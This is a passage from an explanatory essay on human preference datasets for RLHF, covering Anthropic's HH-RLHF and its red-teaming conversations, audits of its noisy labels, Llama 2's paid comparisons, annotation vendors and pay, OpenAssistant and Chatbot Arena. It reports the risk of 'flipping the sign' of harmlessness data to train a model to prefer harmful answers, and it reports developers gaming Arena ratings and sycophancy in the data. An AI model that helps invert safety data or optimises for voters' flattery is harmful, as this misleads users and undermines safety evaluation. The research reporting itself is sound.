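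The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have crowdworkers pick the better answer instead. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback to train for harmlessness.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the April paper and the harmlessness comparisons later. In August 2022 it added 38,961 full red-teaming conversations to the same repository. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes these conversations, whose records include the model's type and size, the crowdworker's rating of how well the attack worked and an anonymous number for each crowdworker. The April paper also reproduces the interface, the basic instructions and parts of the longer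 ones. Anthropic therefore disclosed much more about its collection method than OpenAI had for InstructGPT's training data, but it did not release the 52-billion-parameter models that wrote the answers.

AIKosh, an Indian government data portal, lists *Anthropic HH-RLHF* under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. In its documentation for the red-teaming conversations, Anthropic warns that they include discussions of abuse, violence and self-harm. It says the data is for research, especially research on making models less harmful, and tells readers not to train harmful models with it. The MIT licence contains no such restrictions, so these are in effect requests.

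Bai and colleagues argued that sharing data was the easiest way for researchers to check each other's safety results. They also wanted companies to keep such data separate from commercial data, so that customers' privacy would not be a reason to withhold it. Anthropic could release its data more easily than OpenAI could because paid crowdworkers had written the prompts, and Anthropic had told them in the red-teaming instructions that it might publish their conversations.

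### The misuse objection

Swapping the labels in the harmlessness comparisons produces a dataset for training a model to prefer harmful answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could "flip the sign", and mention that OpenAI once did so by accident, when a bug trained a version of GPT-2 to produce negative sentiment while still writing natural language. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where they accept that language models can cause harm but write that "no such argument can be made for alignment data".

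Ganguli and colleagues took the objection more seriously. They list reasons against releasing the red-teaming conversations, including that the data could be used to train harmful models, reveal weaknesses in deployed systems, upset readers and bring Anthropic bad press. They also cite GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained that June on posts from a message board known for racism. The example shows how easily one person can build a harmful model from public data, but also that doing so doesn't require preference data, which weakens the case against releasing this dataset.

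Ganguli and colleagues replied mainly that the same data is needed to make models safer. Researchers can use it to build classifiers that detect harmful text, automate red teaming and study which attacks succeed. Few could afford to collect it themselves, because the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The team consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who generally favoured release, but still felt that it had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

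Publishing harmful answers from 2022 models probably added little to what a determined person could already do. Harmful answers from today's models could be far more useful to an attacker, so the same reasoning would not apply to them. Ganguli and colleagues expected red teaming to find worse harms as systems improved.

### What audits found

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that by late 2024, other researchers had cited the April paper more than 1,000 times and trained more than 200 models on the dataset. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant citing papers and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference training, as the original DPO experiments did, or cited the paper as background.

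Researchers found many noisy labels in the data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. On about 25% of the comparisons, the models on average gave the rejected answer the higher score, even though they had been trained to score it lower. A reward model trained only on the fifth of comparisons with the most doubtful labels did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved it. In many other pairs, the two answers were almost equally good. For example, when a user wanted help with a running routine, the assistant asked what kind of running they were interested in in one answer, and what kind of program they were looking for in the other.

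The 25% figure happens to match the error rate implied by the 63% agreement, but both depend on every pair having a right answer. Wang and colleagues also checked the human labels by having GPT-4 relabel test comparisons. Its labels matched the human ones on 96% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported the human label, and on 16% of the 500 where they supported it least. GPT-4 has biases of its own, so some of those disagreements may not be human mistakes.

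*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure. A program for finding suspicious labels flagged 39% of HH-RLHF samples, compared with 4% to 6% for two datasets built from ratings. The 39% probably overstates the errors. The 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that the researchers treated each answer as a separate example. When both answers in a comparison are good or both are bad, one can look mislabeled even though the comparison is correct.

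Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmlessness data and judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. One member of the team judged each answer, so another reader might classify some of them differently.

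Rejected answers also can't be assumed to be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs and found that 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Only 8% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

Random labeling errors do surprisingly little damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept most of their accuracy on several datasets until 30% to 40% of the labels had been flipped. Patterns shared by many labels are more worrying because they don't cancel out, as random mistakes partly do. Examples are the failed answers in the harmlessness data and the sycophancy that other researchers have found in the helpfulness data.

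Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect on three small, older models that had received little safety training. When trained on the helpfulness data alone, the models refused almost nothing. When trained on the full dataset, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. One model, a version of GPT-2, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the red-teaming prompts, so the models may have learned to associate these words with harm. Removing every prompt with such a term reduced refusals of safe prompts for two of the three models. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably counted some confused answers as refusals.

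### Why researchers still use it

HH-RLHF remains common in research on training methods. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and *RLHF worked example*, a tutorial from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses it to train a reward model. The dataset is free, fairly large and labelled by people, and researchers can easily compare their results with years of published work. The weak answers in the dataset matter less when every method trains on the same pairs, because the experiment measures the difference between methods.

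Some researchers use the dataset because its labels are noisy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learned more from a reliable subset than from the ambiguous pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) randomly swaps more of the labels to test how well a training method works despite the errors. Results from such tests may not apply to cleaner data, where tolerance of bad labels is less useful.

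The prompts remain more useful than the answers. *PLC-DPO* (2026) trains on both the original dataset and HH-Golden, which keeps the prompts but replaces the preferred answers with better ones. The original pairs are a poor choice for building a new assistant because they are off-policy and come from models much weaker than current ones.

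## Llama 2 and the market for paid human feedback

Meta was one of the developers that trained on HH-RLHF. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a family of language models whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially. For the chat versions, Meta began training its reward models on Anthropic's comparisons in HH-RLHF and other public data while it waited for comparisons from its own paid annotators. The annotators eventually supplied 1,418,091, almost nine times as many as HH-RLHF contains. Meta described the method at length in *Llama 2* (2023) but did not release its annotators' comparisons.

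### Fourteen batches

Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one. They also marked whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The answers came from two versions of the model, with different settings for randomness, to make the pairs more varied. The answers averaged 234 tokens, compared with 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines and trained a reward model for each goal. In 35% of the safety pairs, both answers were unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

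OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced each choice to a winner and a loser. Meta also used the strength of the preference, by changing the loss for one comparison to

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose the preferred answer already scores 1.1 higher. Without a margin the loss is about 0.29. With a margin of 1 it is 0.64, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even though the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. The margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clear-cut pairs.

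Meta received the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Like Anthropic, it repeatedly retrained its reward models and had annotators compare answers from the latest policy, going through five versions of the policy. As with Anthropic's data, later pairs were harder to tell apart. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

Older data remained useful after new data arrived. For most versions, Meta sampled many answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

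Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated in July 2023 that the comparisons had cost Meta more than $8 million at market rates, after first publishing a figure of $20 million. The lower figure is a little under $6 per comparison. Meta also bought 27,540 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and these worked better than millions of examples from public and other outside sources. It then checked 180 of them and found that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so it made more sense to pay people to judge answers than to write them.

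### How reward models trained on public data compared

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models, and tried three other judges on the same pairs. Two were reward models trained on public data: SteamSHP-XL and one from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The third was GPT-4, which Meta prompted to choose the better answer. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the annotators.

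| Judge | Meta's helpfulness pairs | Meta's safety pairs | Anthropic's helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | no result |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% |

The two public reward models did little better on Llama 2's answers than guessing, which would score 50%. The OpenAssistant model trailed Meta's helpfulness model by 4.3 points on Anthropic's pairs and by 9.4 points on Meta's own, as one would expect if reward models need on-policy data.

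This was an unfair comparison of public and private data, though. OpenAssistant had started from DeBERTa V3 Large, a much smaller language model than Llama 2, and Interconnects wondered why Meta had chosen a reward model that few open-source developers rated highly. Meta's models had also been trained on comparisons made under the same guidelines as the test pairs, which gave them an advantage. They had been trained on public data too, so the results don't isolate what the private comparisons contributed. A better test would train separate copies of the same language model on public and private data.

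Even Meta's helpfulness model got more than a third of the helpfulness pairs wrong. It was less accurate when the choice was close, matching annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those where they were nearly indifferent.

Meta paid for 1.4 million comparisons, but it also kept free public ones in the reward models' training data to the end. It found no sign that the public data hurt, and thought it might make the reward models harder for the policy to exploit.

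### How a purchase works

Most teams that want human comparisons go to a vendor, which recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert compares finding a vendor to getting scarce computer chips, because both depend on whom you know. Vendors can organize only so many capable people at once, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a new team may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win further orders.

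The buyer and the vendor then agree on the annotators' instructions. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to book annotators weeks ahead. The buyer can't easily postpone the work if its model isn't ready, because the vendor has planned its workforce around other customers.

A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. At the price Lambert's estimate implies for Llama 2, $500,000 would buy just under 90,000 comparisons, a little over half the number in HH-RLHF. The buyer spends the first weeks on calibration, inspecting the labels, trying them in training and asking the vendor for changes. It throws out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

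This schedule is hard on beginners, because a team without working training code can't tell the vendor what to correct and may spend the last weeks paying people to compare answers from a model it has no confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons probably never contribute to a finished model. Some vendors also delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and others advertised customers they had never worked for.

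Contract terms matter most to teams that want to publish their data. Lambert warns that a vendor's default terms often forbid the buyer to publish what it has bought. One likely reason is that vendors want to resell the data. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, notes that the vendor Surge AI also sells finished datasets off the shelf. Few customers would pay for a dataset that was already online. A team can negotiate different terms, but only if it considers publication before it signs.

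### What vendors earn and what they keep

An order for training data can reveal what a company wants its next model to do, so a vendor that sells to competing AI companies needs all of them to trust it. Scale AI, founded in 2016, supplied Google, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, which gave Meta's rivals reason to worry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google also planned to leave, after spending $150 million with Scale in 2024 and budgeting $200 million for 2025.

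In November 2025, Scale's chief financial officer told CNBC (2025) that the company was independent and "still in business with all our customers". Its website did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that several AI companies had mostly stopped using Scale. Scale AI (2026) says that its data business grew in 2025, did best in the second half of the year and is now profitable. These accounts can all be true if Meta and newer customers, such as robotics companies, made up for the lost orders.

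The largest vendors are private companies, so their revenues come from leaks, estimates and their own statements.

| Vendor | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million | just under $1 billion | unknown |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | unknown | unknown |
| Mercor | unknown | about $360 million | $614 million |

Scale provided its figures for Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), and they include software for companies and governments. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported Surge's revenue for Reuters. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's revenue closer to $1 billion a year in January 2026. They also put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Scale's own number.

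Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring platform, has grown fastest. The Information obtained financial documents showing that its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build large general-purpose models. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Part of the money went to employees selling their shares.

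Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds. Mercor's gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If a third of the $614 million stayed with the company, it had roughly $200 million for its own staff, computing and profit. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) gives the better-known figure of $2 billion a year, which is an annualized rate for June 2026, before Mercor pays its contractors.

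Vendors can lose this income quickly. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI is building its own human data team, and Kourabi and Patel expect this to save OpenAI the margins that vendors charge.

Vendors earn only part of their revenue from comparisons. They also sell problems, solutions and grading rules written by experts, as well as simulated software for training agents. A copy of one website costs around $20,000. None of the published totals shows how much the industry spends on preference data.

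### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge and Mercor, and divided the total by the cost of the final training runs of leading models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

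The two totals don't cover the same things. The first includes work for every customer and purpose. Scale's 2024 revenue, for example, includes sales to the Pentagon and $150 million from Google, although Zhu and Kang name no Google model in their list. The second leaves out experiments, failed runs and all other models. These choices push the ratio up. (Leaving out the annotators that AI companies employ directly pushes it down, probably by less.)

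A broader count of computing for 2025 supports the opposite conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts OpenAI's expected spending on training that year at over $9 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, for a total of more than $13 billion. Scale, Surge and Mercor took in about $2.4 billion from all their customers, if Surge's revenue was near $1 billion.

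Computing budgets have continued to grow. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes serving customers as well as training. By comparison, Mercor would collect about $500 million a quarter from all its clients at its June rate.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be right as a measure of total spending. Scale and Surge alone took in almost $1.9 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would put their combined 2023 revenue at about $21 million. But Scale's lifetime revenue, $2.5 billion according to Forbes, exceeds what it earned in 2024 and 2025 by several hundred million dollars, most of which presumably came from earlier years.

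Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor drives most of the growth figure and caution that such rates won't last. But Hornstein reports in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor had only $10 million in gross revenue two years before mid-2026, far too little to move an industry total of nearly $2 billion. Averaging the companies' separate growth rates might give 88, because one of them started with almost no revenue.

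Zhu and Kang's case is stronger for small projects. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns requests into database queries, took about $360 of computing to train. They assume a price of $100 for each of its 600 training examples, or $60,000 in total. Even at $10 each, the examples would cost about 17 times as much as the computing. Human data could easily be the largest expense for a university group adapting an open model, and a free dataset could remove most of that expense.

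### Rating real conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors rate replies to real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, and sometimes the whole conversation. The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several replies. Good replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses the contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

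The InstructGPT team had used customers' prompts too, but the conversations in Project Lily can be much more personal. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past uses of ChatGPT, which can include where in the world that person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

OpenAI told 404 Media for a September 2026 report that it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. It acknowledges that the filter can miss some, and contractors have instructions to escalate any they find. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. An open dataset of such conversations would be very hard to publish.

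Pay for rating and related work varies widely. One worker told Nieman Lab that most projects on Outlier, Scale's platform for annotators, paid $17 to $20 an hour. The worker checked replies in real, anonymized chats and called the income "incredibly helpful". According to Contrary Research, Surge's platform, Data Annotation, advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026 and $75 to $150 for specialists such as engineers and lawyers. Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a summary of a Business Insider report, describes 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers earning at least $50 an hour to create material about their occupations. The vendor Handshake offers experts up to $500.

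An hourly rate is a poor guide to income if work is irregular or partly unpaid. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, Scale's annotators described lower pay, unpaid onboarding and less work after the Meta deal. Surge faces a class action accusing it of denying employees benefits by treating them as independent contractors. The company calls the suit "without merit". Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes an investigation into the "overworked, underpaid" people who rate Google's AI. One of them, a technical writer from Texas, had expected to write but instead rated and moderated a model's output.

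The lowest pay in these reports was for a different kind of labelling. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama labelled disturbing text so that OpenAI could train a filter. Two workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. According to LADbible, Sama told reporters that the number was 70 and that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. Sama said its rate of $12.50 also covered benefits, infrastructure and quality checks.

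### Money, experts and fresh comparisons

Open datasets most directly help researchers who are short of money. A $500,000 contract is a minor expense for OpenAI, but more than most academic groups could spend on one experiment, especially when they may have to discard the first few batches of data.

A shortage of experts is harder to relieve, even for rich companies. Foody claims that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are getting paid to train models. If contractors received two-thirds of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, they averaged about $80 each over those six months. Most must have done little or no paid work, and presumably far fewer than five million can judge an advanced proof or an unusual diagnosis at short notice. Publishing an expert's judgements lets many teams use them, but only for questions the expert has already considered.

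Fresh comparisons are also scarce because they lose value whenever the model changes. If Meta had released its data in 2023, researchers could have audited the safety labels and measured how much of its reward models' advantage came from the comparisons, but today the 1.4 million judgements would still be about answers from Llama 2 and its predecessors. A team that needs comparisons between its own model's answers has to pay annotators again, use AI feedback, which is far cheaper, or find people who will judge the answers for free.

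## OpenAssistant and Chatbot Arena: feedback given for free

Two projects from 2023 collected human judgements without paying for them. OpenAssistant recruited volunteers to build a public training dataset. Chatbot Arena gave visitors free use of AI models and asked them to vote on the answers. It collected the votes to rank the models, but the votes also turned out to be valuable training data.

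### Conversation trees

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenAssistant dataset, in which people wrote nearly all the answers, unlike most preference datasets, where a model writes them. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and other volunteers, playing the assistant, each wrote a reply. Further volunteers, playing the user, then responded to those replies. The messages form a tree, and any path down from the opening prompt is a possible conversation. Replies to the same message can be compared, and the best-ranked path can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning.

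The website split this work into small tasks, so volunteers could contribute even if they stayed only a few minutes. They could write a prompt, reply as the user or the assistant, label a message, or rank the replies to it. They used labels to flag spam and breaches of the guidelines (such as hate speech or personal information), and to rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale.

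Because the volunteers were unpaid, OpenAssistant's organizers had little control over which tasks they chose. So many volunteers chose to write opening prompts that the organizers used a lottery to decide which ones would grow into conversation trees. Replying as the assistant took more effort and often some research, so it earned more points on the site's leaderboards, though many of those points depended on other volunteers later ranking the reply highly. Even so, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees consist of a single prompt that never left the lottery, and only 10,968 are complete.

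Several volunteers checked each opening prompt before anyone could reply to it, because dozens of later tasks might depend on it. The site automatically removed messages that multiple people marked as spam, and human moderators reviewed messages with other serious labels. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most reports and negative labels.

Several volunteers ranked the same replies, often in different orders. OpenAssistant merged their rankings using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule. The standard version compares every pair of replies and counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these results one at a time, from the most lopsided to the closest, and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

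More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks for OpenAssistant. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Of the messages, 8,576 are machine-written. Anyone can use the dataset under a permissive licence.

### Who volunteered and what their data could train

Of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and their median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, and the organizers had advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so the respondents were mostly the keenest contributors. These people also matter most, because a small number of users wrote a large share of the data. English is the most common language in the data. Spanish is second because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had promoted the site.

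Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the dataset consistently beat the models they started from, though their results are somewhat mixed. On a set of standard language tests, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model stayed at 60.3. All the models were far behind ChatGPT at programming. In one test, the best of them solved 20% of the problems and ChatGPT solved 72%.

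Reinforcement learning on the volunteers' rankings helped less than it had for InstructGPT. It improved a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score in one chat ranking, but lowered its programming score from 20% to 15% and made little difference on two other tests. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the rankings were part of the reason, because volunteers had ranked answers written by people instead of by the model in training, an extreme case of off-policy data. The team planned to collect rankings of its own models' answers next. The organizers declared the project complete later in 2023.

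### How a blind vote becomes a rating

Chatbot Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. If the visitor continues, two newly drawn models take over, and both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation.

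Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, but gives a score to each model instead of each answer. It uses a scale familiar from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' ratings. A model rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of votes, leaving ties aside, and one rated 10 points higher about 51%. Arena calculates the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, so two models can be ranked through shared opponents even if they have never been compared directly. Only differences between ratings matter, so Arena fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and rates the others relative to it (LMArena, 2025). It can also add terms for the length and formatting of answers, to estimate how models would rank if their answers were similar in both.

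LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reported 53,000 votes in the first three months. Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes, from over 700 million conversations, by June 2026.

### What Arena has published

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, saw its first data release partly as a substitute for the comparisons Meta had bought for Llama 2 and kept private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), an audit of Arena, lists two more public datasets, and LMArena released another that summer.

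| Published | Contents | Includes what users wrote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 33,000 conversations with votes | Yes |
| By April 2025 | 100,000 conversations with votes | Yes |
| By April 2025 | 1.9 million votes | No |
| July 2025 | 140,000 conversations with votes | Yes |
| April 2026 | Every rating published since 2023 | No |

The July 2025 release covers votes from 17 April to 25 July in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, which permits any use that credits the source. The newest release, the Arena leaderboard history, contains no individual votes.

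Only the three sets with conversations can train a reward model. Together they hold about 273,000 votes, or 0.3% of those cast by June 2026. Arena's *FAQ* now describes a narrower set of data than the 2025 release. It says the company does not publish full conversation logs, for "privacy and methodological reasons", and that the available data includes prompts, results and model names.

Arena, which collects the votes, became a company in April 2025, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. That September it began selling AI developers and other businesses evaluations that included samples of the feedback. LMArena promised at the time that "key datasets" would remain public and that paying customers would get no preferential treatment. Annualized revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1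 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports. Much of the company's value comes from data that it would give away by publishing everything.

A public body has less reason to withhold votes. The French government opened its own arena in October 2024 to collect preferences from French speakers. The arena had received more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and it releases its data continuously under an open licence, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

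### Visitors, volunteers and paid annotators

Paid annotators complete assigned tasks under written instructions, and the buyer can reject careless work. Arena's visitors instead ask about whatever they like and judge the answers by their own standards. They know what they wanted from a prompt, but their reasons for preferring an answer aren't recorded, and they aren't required to check facts before voting. In July 2026, Arena added a leaderboard that also accounts for the accuracy of answers.

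Visitors' prompts are closer to everyday use than prompts invented by annotators, but the visitors are an unusual group. Singh and colleagues note that they lean towards software developers, who like puzzles and trick questions. Dozens of the 33,000 conversations from 2023 mention *Star Trek*, while none mention Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded work on long documents.

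The two projects' contributors also have different motives. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave their time to an open-source project, and over 95% of those surveyed were glad they had. Arena's visitors get access to models in return. In *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (Bloomberg, 2025), a product manager at Scale AI, which runs a similar unpaid ranking, said contributors see voting as a perk because it comes with free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. People who came for the models have little reason to compare two long answers carefully.

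Visitors provide a steadier supply of fresh comparisons than either of the other groups. A developer with a model on the site can get judgements of that model's own answers without hiring anyone. People who rely on the public releases get the same kind of data late. The conversations published in July 2025 compare models that have since been replaced several times.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues examined this difference in access. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started the audit after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's open-weight models less often than expected. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site and used the prompts Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

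*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for reporting that a developer could put an unreleased model on Chatbot Arena under a codename, learn its rating and withdraw it without the public seeing the result. The paper counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. It found none from academic labs.

Testing many versions and publishing the best one inflates a rating, because the top score probably reflects luck as well as quality. The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, shrinking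 to nothing as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation supports Arena's position on how much luck contributes. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. Among 50 identical models, the highest rating would be about 14 points too high on average. For the best of 10 versions to score 100 points above their average, the versions' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the 6 that chance produces.

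Cohere also tested this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap was within the margin of error, which is correct, though the published order still made one copy look better. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If that gap reflects a real difference in what voters like, new votes won't remove it. Arena sees no problem here, since it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. That defence is fair if every developer has the same opportunity.

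Arena says that they do, and that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But the LMSYS (2024) policy described testing a single unreleased model. LMArena explicitly permitted testing several versions only in a policy issued after the audit. Arena also promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, to label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

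The audit also found large differences in how much data developers received. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena countered that open models appeared in 40.9% of the data. The two sides mostly disagree about what "open" means. The audit counts models with open weights separately, at 29.7%, and including them would bring its open share to 38.6%.

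Some of the imbalance comes from Arena's decision to show leading models more often, which it says visitors want. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Another cause is where the models are hosted. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to it, but one whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of that model's data.

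### Training for the test

To measure how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same number of examples, changing only the share that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o to choose the better answer. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

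| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena pointed out that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would climb the real leaderboard by the same amount. Singh and colleagues read the result as a sign of overfitting. A more favourable explanation is that, as with InstructGPT's customer prompts, a model trained on Arena conversations may have learned to answer the kinds of things people ask. A multiple-choice exam can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would use requests from people who never visit Arena.

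Repeated prompts are stronger evidence that old data previews the test. In the 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere, about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Arena's published votes show what voters reward, whether that is accuracy, a friendly tone or flattery. Although Arena has no answer key for a model to memorize, as an ordinary exam does, a developer that trains on enough of these votes can raise its model's rating without making the model more useful to people other than the voters. This is another form of over-optimization, with the voters in place of the reward model.

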